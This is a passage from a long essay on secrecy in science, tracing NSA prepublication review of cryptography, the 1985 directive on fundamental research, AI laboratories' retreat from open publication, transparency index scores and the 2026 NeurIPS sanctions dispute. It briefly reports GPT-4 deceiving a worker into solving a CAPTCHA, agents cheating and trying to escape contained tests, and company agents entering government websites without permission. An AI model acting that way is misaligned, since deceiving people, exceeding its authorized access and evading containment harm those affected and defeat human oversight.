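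The NSA also tried to influence grants. According to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), it claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund cryptography research. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university science, found no basis for this. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but would not accept objections without reasons. The NSA's reviewers returned the most important proposal, Rivest's, without comment because it described the project so generally, and the NSF helped pay for RSA.

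In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that his results would end up classified, and the NSF funded him instead. The grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision before publishing it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest, and the NSF negotiated milder ones.

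### Voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA in the week of Meyer's letter. He visited researchers in California to ask why they wanted codes, since he knew of few buyers except governments and drug dealers. They told him that commercial computers would soon need protection. Inman still wanted some control over publication. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration was interested. He then asked for help from the American Council on Education, which represents universities, and it convened a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

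In 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review:

1. The NSA would say which subjects concerned it, after consulting the scientific societies.
2. Authors would send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly, and explain as far as it could any cuts, changes or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

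Authors could refuse to take part, and could publish even after losing an appeal. Davida alone dissented from the report. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge of working code systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory. American physicists had let colleagues withhold their papers on fission in 1940, during a war, but this time intelligence officials would review the papers, and in peacetime.

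About 46 papers had gone through the system by 1982. The NSA found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction, though he does not say what the authors changed. Pierce, writing two years later, called the system a failure and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because 46 papers is a lot for a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. Perhaps a few willing institutions supplied most of them. MIT already routinely sent the agency all its cryptography papers.

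The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. A journal received each paper at the same time as the agency, so officials feared that a "blockbuster" result might become public before they could respond. Wallerstein considered the scheme workable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and because the NSA understood the subject and rarely objected. He warned that other sciences lacked these advantages.

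Cryptography soon lost them as well. Inman later recalled that the system lasted about ten years and "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. By 1989 even Xerox, a company with government business, had trouble containing a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977. Xerox had held the paper back, saying the NSA had asked it not to publish, but the agency had no record of a review. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* reports that one of Merkle's reviewers objected to the restriction and gave a copy to John Gilmore, who circulated it. Journal editors could not prevent this form of the unilateralist's curse.

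The NSA had other ways to slow the spread of strong codes, and they probably mattered more than the review. It got the Office of Naval Research to promise to consult it on grants, and it influenced the national standards that manufacturers followed. Inman has since said that the damage was smaller than he expected, because for years hardly anyone outside government wanted strong encryption. He also said that if he could decide again, he would care more about quickly getting good codes to companies, whose secrets foreign spies now steal. Hellman has had regrets too, and admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

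### The Corson report

The dispute over cryptography was part of a larger one about Soviet use of American technology. In August 1982 federal departments forced more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optics conference in San Diego by threatening to apply the export rules. The Defense Department and the NSF had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University.

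His panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that damaging leaks had occurred, but officials had shown the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused one. The Soviet Union had gained more from legal equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade than from open communication among scientists.

The panel favored "security by accomplishment" over security through secrecy. Like Polanyi, it argued that scientists make faster progress when they can see each other's work. Soviet scientists could read the same papers, but the panel thought American industry would stay ahead because it turned ideas into products faster. Secrecy would delay rivals only briefly, since the most important fact about a technology is usually that it works, and using it reveals this. The panel's example of success was the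 transistor, which American firms exploited after its inventors shared what they knew in the early 1950s.

The argument was weaker for what the panel called know-how, the practical recipes that turn a principle into a product. People learn these by working together for months, so a long visit to a laboratory could be riskier than a paper. The panel accepted limited controls on unclassified university research if it met all of four conditions:

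- the field moves fast, and science soon becomes application;
- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the only sources are the United States and friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Aerodynamics research had obvious military value but failed the first test because the field was mature. For research that passed, such as part of microelectronics, a contract could keep certain foreign nationals off a project or give the government sixty days to comment on a manuscript. The panel said the university should keep the final say on publishing unless the government classified the work.

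### National Security Decision Directive 189

The Reagan administration turned much of this into policy on 21 September 1985. Its directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

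The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. An agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. This rule was stricter than Corson's because it left out his middle category of unclassified research with special conditions. A researcher who accepts an unclassified grant should know from the start that the agency cannot later impose restrictions short of classification.

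However, the directive's ban on other restrictions ends with "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Arms Export Control Act, which Meyer had invoked, was such a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported academics' relief at the directive but warned that a careful reader would find a loophole.

Export controls still troubled universities. Officials can treat showing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that the government had used the rules against academic work at open meetings. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, sought to have the directive reaffirmed. It said the directive excluded university research from export controls, which goes further than the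 text does. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed later that year that the policy remained in effect. The Pentagon restated the policy in 2008 and again in a nearly identical memo by Ashton Carter, then an under secretary. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, could not tell what had prompted Carter's memo.

Newer research-security rules mostly restrict people rather than papers. Since 2021, presidential orders have required agencies to make grant applicants disclose their foreign appointments and funding. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. Neither rule classifies results, so both are compatible with the directive, but they make it riskier for an American scientist to work with a Chinese one. They are closer to Corson's worry about know-how than to the directive, which deals with publication.

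The directive has no expiry date, and no president is known to have withdrawn it. In 2025 universities still relied on it, along with the export regulations' exemption for fundamental research. But it is an executive policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress, and statutes such as sanctions law override it. In 2026 sanctions law led to a dispute over who could submit papers to the AI conference NeurIPS.

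### Three tests from frontier AI

If the NSF pays a university group to find a cheaper way to train language models, and the group writes a paper, the work is fundamental research under the directive. If the government thinks the method would help China's army, it can restrict the work only by classifying it or relying on a statute. The work's status is less clear if the group tested its method on a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Details the company won't let anyone publish are proprietary, even if a federal grant paid the researchers' salaries.

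A company's unpublished training method falls outside the definition because the company paid for it and keeps it secret for commercial reasons. The directive therefore doesn't protect the method from government control, but it doesn't require the company to disclose it either. If the company decides to publish, its best protection is probably the constitutional argument that the Justice Department accepted in 1978, because the directive's rule on classification covers only federally funded work.

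Model weights are the hardest case, because whether the directive covers them depends on who trained them and whether they were released. Weights that a university trains on a federal grant and releases with its paper are arguably a product of fundamental research. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers while selling access to the model count as industrial production. Meta shared the weights of its Llama models widely but had paid for the training itself, so they meet the definition's publication test but are not covered by the rule protecting federally funded results. Separately, in January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but the next administration abandoned it in May, just before companies had to comply.

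The reasoning behind the settlement also applies less well to model weights. Corson's panel could tolerate open papers because a rival still had to acquire the know-how and build the product, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product. Unpublished training methods resemble the recipes that worried the panel, and they plainly meet its first two conditions. Whether they meet the fourth depends on the method. Chinese laboratories already know many of the techniques American ones use, so controlling those would achieve little, but a technique that only one American firm has found could meet the condition.

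The 1985 directive protected universities from a government that wanted to stop them publishing, but it does not require private laboratories to publish. OpenAI or Anthropic could stop releasing papers without breaching it, and a federal agency could not cite it to make them share a safety finding with a competitor. It also commits only the United States, so it does not protect Chinese researchers if their own government decides to classify what they know.

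## AI laboratories, 2015 to 2026: from open publication to selective disclosure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. No law or grant required it to publish anything, but it promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. In March 2023, the company released GPT-4, then its most capable model, without disclosing even its size.

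OpenAI's founders had never planned to publish everything forever. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. On an early web page about its mission, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to create formal processes for withholding some of it in the long term. The public therefore knew early on that OpenAI might become more secretive. It learned that the openness was partly a way to hire people only in 2024, when OpenAI released the email after Musk had sued the company.

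### The Charter and the Asilomar AI Principles

OpenAI predicted in its April 2018 Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was close to the partial openness that Bostrom had recommended a year earlier. The Charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

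It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

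A team that kept this promise would mind less if a rival won, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this reduces corner-cutting. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and it could judge neither well if the rival kept its work secret. No other leading laboratory is known to have made the same promise in return.

Much of the field had already endorsed the general idea. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The principles included a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers and developers, and active cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Sutskever signed, as did Demis Hassabis,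 the head of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook.

Unlike the Berg letter of 1974, the AI principles named no experiments to avoid, so a company could publish less every year and rush its safety tests without clearly breaking the principles. No funder enforced them either.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first withheld a model, GPT-2, on safety grounds in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations, so OpenAI published only a paper and the weights of a much smaller version, then released larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

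In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, had already published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. As in the unilateralist's curse, his restraint could not keep the model from the public because two other people had decided to publish it.

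In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited the episode with teaching the company "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. The fear looks exaggerated now, but finding that out was worth a nine-month delay.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

In 2019 OpenAI also created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it still reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and described the mixture of texts used to train it, but it withheld the weights and sold access to the model.

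In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI also stopped disclosing the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. It cited competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

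OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-4's dangers. It published a system card, a document describing a model's risks, how the developer tested for them and what it did about them. In one test described in the card, run by outside researchers, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

OpenAI has since continued to share some safety work. It set up a blog for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The first post, *Hello World*, promised work that the company would not otherwise have published. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models.

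### What became of the pledge to stop competing

Early in 2023, OpenAI still presented the pledge as a safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the pledge alongside a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to keep the company from chasing unlimited profits at the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI dropped the cap when it became a more conventional business in October 2025.

Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the five principles Altman published in April 2026 omitted the pledge. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival build AGI first.

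OpenAI is not known to have formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But that month OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work, so the promise seems to have lapsed without anyone invoking it. Keeping it would now be very expensive. SoftBank alone completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in late 2025, and a company that stopped competing would have to explain to its shareholders why it was giving its expertise to someone else.

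On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they wanted many companies to succeed, rather than one to win a race. They asked companies to compete under common safety standards, so that careful developers would not lose out to careless ones. Unlike the 2018 pledge, which OpenAI could have honoured on its own, common standards need its competitors' consent. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

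### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and most of its rivals, in 2017. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that publishing had become harder at Google DeepMind. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could go out. One researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish.

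An embargo on new techniques protects a lead over competitors, but a former researcher told the Financial Times that the company had also blocked a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than GPT-4. If so, a process for protecting trade secrets also kept outsiders from seeing an unwelcome safety result.

Meta stayed open for longer. It released the weights of its Llama models from 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that this did not threaten its revenue because its business was not selling access to models. Llama 4 disappointed many people in 2025, and Zuckerberg wrote that summer that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release its weights. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the American government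 to lower barriers for open models. Meta now seems to decide separately for each model whether to release the weights.

### Scores for transparency

Researchers have measured these changes since 2023. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and other resources used to build the company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and its effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't. Companies could then respond to their scores.

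The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but part of this rise and fall comes from changes in the method. Companies first submitted reports in 2024, and in doing so published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the team replaced many indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Following the six companies that appear in every edition removes the effect of the newcomers:

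| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

On this comparison, the average fell by 11 points in 2025, not 17. The harder indicators explain some of the remaining fall, though nobody has worked out how much. Some companies plainly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late in publishing its documents on Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency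 Index* (2025).

Most companies now publish the results of tests of their models' capabilities and risks, usually in system cards. Wan and colleagues found that these reports often lacked the code, instructions and other details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Google no points for disclosing basic information such as model size and architecture.

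OpenAI's perplexity figures of November 2026 are also hard to check. Hindustan Times reported that the company measured them on a private snapshot of its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz added that laboratories divide text into units differently, which changes the scores, and that the figures leave out everything a model learns after its initial training.

A commercial developer can be more open. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to reproduce it. But IBM, like the other two companies in the top three, mainly sells to other businesses, and it is not racing to build the most capable model.

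### Researchers leave the universities

Merton expected other experts to keep scientists honest, but many AI experts now work for the companies that need checking. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's leaders, joined Google in October 2025, though the team had already settled the scores and he took no further part.

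*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for the AI labs, which it calls a "Silicon Tower". People at the labs use models months ahead of those available to the public. OpenAI estimates that its AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. Professors who stay at universities remain free to publish but lack access to the systems that most need independent study.

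This movement also spreads knowledge between companies, because engineers who change employers remember which experiments failed. Even a company that prohibits publication can't stop departing researchers from using what they have learned.

### Open weights from China and Europe

While American laboratories were disclosing less, several Chinese ones released the weights of their best models. DeepSeek also published unusually detailed papers. In December 2024 it reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters and took about 2.8 million GPU hours to train on Nvidia H800 chips. OpenAI had published no such figures for GPT-4. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed.

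Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing much of how it was made. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its code and training data. The transparency index also covers data, risks and use, so DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, fell from 55 to 18. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released a national model's data and training code as well as its weights.

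Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, and can remove the safeguards by training the model a little more. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Chinese laboratories are much less open about accidents. Their papers from 2026 describe agents that cheated and tried to escape from contained tests, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. But managers and officials would decide whether a serious incident appeared in a paper. Chinese rules require companies to report such incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. American companies have been more forthcoming, though not always promptly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry after the company's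 agents entered government websites without permission, and admitted that OpenAI should have told the government sooner.

China's government may also stop companies that want to disclose more. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already public. It then took the list down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. But some companies choose not to disclose, in China and elsewhere. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

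### What a lag of four months implies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla, which cites this figure, calculated a similar lag from METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The best closed models completed tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models did. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so gaining that lead would have taken them about 4.4 months (log₂(1.74) × 5.5).

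Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones, but the gap has changed too often to rely on that. In 2024 Epoch estimated that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By late November 2026 Anthropic's newest model was well ahead of the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap may since have widened again.

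The short lag between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggests that secrecy about methods delays competitors by months rather than years. OpenAI released o1 in preview in September 2024. The model worked through problems in a long chain of reasoning that the company hid from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper explaining how to train such a system. OpenAI had kept its training method secret but, as Corson's panel would have expected, it could not conceal that a model did better when it reasoned at length.

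Secrecy may still slow followers more than the average lag suggests. The lag runs from one public release to another, so it leaves out the months in which a closed laboratory uses a model only internally. It also does not show how slowly followers would progress if they could not learn from the leaders' products. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that copying roughly halves the American lead. If so, the leaders could lengthen their lead more by guarding their models' outputs than by withholding papers.

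Four months is little time for final safety work, and less than the six months in Bostrom's example. If a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, open-weight developers may also soon release an equivalent with removable safeguards, unless they hold back too. Until then, the company can warn the people most at risk and help them prepare. When Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to a few trusted organisations, because attackers could have used it to find security flaws.

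### Why laboratories close

The evidence is clearest for commercial motives. Sutskever ranked competition above safety in 2023 as a reason to disclose less, and the reported DeepMind embargo applied to papers of strategic value. OpenAI's need for investors grew over the same years. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the company cut its mission statement to a single sentence in its 2024 tax filing, dropping the earlier claim to be free of any need for financial return. Legal risk also discourages disclosure. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a company that lists its training data may give future claimants evidence against it.

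Safety explains particular decisions, such as the delay of GPT-2 and the limited release of Mythos, but not the general pattern. Ten of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed nothing about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use, although such figures would be of little help to anyone building a weapon. A company that withheld information only for safety would also be eager to publish its test methods and failures, but Wan and colleagues found large gaps in these disclosures. OpenAI's perplexity figures count in its favour, because Pachocki published them while acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood.

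Security is harder to separate from the other two, because a stolen model costs its owner money and may also help an enemy's military. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama for military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it, which shows that a licence offers little protection once the weights are public. Governments have also begun to restrict access themselves. For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos. A laboratory needs permission to reopen if a government ordered it to close, whereas one that closed for commercial reasons can reopen when its interests change, as Meta partly did with Muse Glimmer.

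## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026: state rules reach a scientific conference

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, where other fields use journals. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, which first met in 1987. Google's researchers presented the transformer there in 2017. In March 2026 the organisers announced that institutions under American sanctions could no longer submit papers. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the organisers apologised and dropped most of the rule within four days of announcing it.

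### Who writes the papers

Researchers from both countries go to NeurIPS to get expert reviews of their work, hear about new results and find jobs. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor of the 2025 meeting in San Diego and ran a recruiting booth there, according to KrASIA. Researchers submitted more than 21,500 papers that year, up from just under 9,500 in 2020 (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

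China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis quoted by The Wire China. A blog post, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12% to 15%, which is hard to reconcile with that analysis. The post also cites an estimate by The Economist that about half of the 2025 papers had an author with a Chinese academic background, and many of these authors now work abroad.

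Dmytro Lopushanskyy examined the 5,356 papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR, another of the field's three leading conferences. He found that mainland China accounted for 43.7%, the United States for 31.9% and Hong Kong for 7.7%, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. American institutions still led among the papers chosen for oral presentation, with about 40% to China's 30%. Four Chinese companies, including Huawei, contributed 447 papers between them, so a conference that excluded sanctioned firms could lose a noticeable amount of research.

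### Four days in March

The organisers published their handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. They wrote that the NeurIPS Foundation, a Californian non-profit, could not legally provide "services" such as peer review, editing and publishing to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it would not accept these institutions' papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions. In earlier years, organisers had usually handled such restrictions case by case after accepting a paper, according to a Caixin report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

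On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a society of computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities consult when they promote staff. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott the next day and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that two Tencent researchers had declined senior roles at the conference.

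Some researchers outside China protested too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, refused to review papers. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

On 27 March NeurIPS (2026) apologised. Its organisers said they had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than they had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They changed the link and narrowed the rule.

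The Chinese societies had influence because NeurIPS depended on their members. The conference used more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025. It could have replaced lost papers by accepting others, but with fewer reviewers it would have made worse decisions. Its organisers could also give way easily, because the law had never required the part of the rule they dropped. The boycott did not change American sanctions, and the organisers kept the part of the rule they believed those sanctions required.

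### The list the law required and the list NeurIPS cited

The dispute turned on the difference between several American lists, and a company can be on more than one of them.

| List | Who keeps it | Main effect | Barred by the first rule? | Barred by the revised rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Freezes assets and bans almost all dealings with Americans | Yes | Yes |
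| Chinese military-industrial companies that are not SDNs | Treasury | Stops Americans from trading the companies' securities | Yes | No |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Restricts exports of American technology | Reports differ | No |

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second list, which has nothing to do with publishing, but the first rule still covered them because OFAC's tool searches both Treasury lists. Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the database also included the Entity List, though a different department maintains that list.

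News reports often confused the lists. Caixin put Huawei, SMIC and three other companies on the SDN list. Yicai Global (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, appears to have quoted the revised wording as if it came from the original handbook, which made the first rule look narrower than it was. NeurIPS's corrected page, *Institutional Eligibility*, also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury Department.

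NeurIPS now accepts papers from institutions that are not SDNs, but it still refuses papers from SDNs and from anyone it "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with one. Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, though reports often describe the list as aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers.

It is also unclear whether the law requires even the narrower rule. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, and accepted that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed. In a 2024 settlement, it agreed that letting sanctioned people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service, but only under narrow conditions. Reviewing a paper may involve more help than letting someone speak, since reviewers suggest improvements, and no court has decided whether reviewing counts as a service.

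A similar dispute in 2019 ended with an assurance from the government. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. The department then clarified that its export rules, which exempt fundamental research in keeping with Directive 189, did not cover peer review. OFAC gave NeurIPS no such assurance in 2026. The foundation narrowed the rule on its own reading of the law, so it could widen the rule again if its lawyers became more worried. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, thought the organisers should at least have told researchers whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

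### What the Chinese association kept

On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Researchers applying for CAST projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements.

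CAST kept these measures after the apology but clarified their limits on 31 March. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, scholars could still submit papers and attend with other funding, and CAST would attach no political or moral meaning to their choice. It would recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier as before. Scholars could ask the relevant Chinese scientific society to assess their 2026 papers, and CAST would accept its assessment. CAST left open how it would treat papers from 2027 onwards. Other institutions could set their own rules.

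This was much milder than a ban, but a young researcher in China might not rely on assurances that a paper would do no political harm. A Chinese scientist who had helped run NeurIPS reviewing told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that colleagues would see submitting as "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher could not decide whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different interests.

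CAST objected to more than the wrong link. Its supporters also asked why American sanctions should govern an international conference at all. No member of the foundation's board in 2025 came from a mainland Chinese institution, although Chinese researchers supplied many of the papers and reviews. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the 2026 organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

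### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

The available signs suggest that the boycott did not last, though NeurIPS does not seem to have published a national breakdown of its 2026 submissions, and the conference was not due to open until 6 December. In late May, after the deadline for papers, myhuiban's *Conference Information*, a third-party listing, still showed NeurIPS with the China Computer Federation's top grade. Staff from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group helped to organise the meeting. NeurIPS (2026) also received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before. However, the conference had added venues, and nobody has shown how many of the proposals came from China.

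The programme gives a Chinese institution more prominence than before. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was to give an invited talk on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！* (2026) describes him as the first person employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. He previously worked at Microsoft's research division for more than twenty years.

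IJCAI, an older AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation had lowered its grade for IJCAI from A to B, but Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concluded that the federation's grades may matter less than people assume. A lower grade is much weaker than a call to boycott, but the figures suggest that researchers will keep submitting to a conference they value even when an official body lowers its grade.

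Chinese researchers were the largest national group registered for the IJCAI meeting in Bremen, with 669 registrations, but fewer attended. A senior organiser said the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many of them visas. Roudi has never attended NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes an Iranian so much time.

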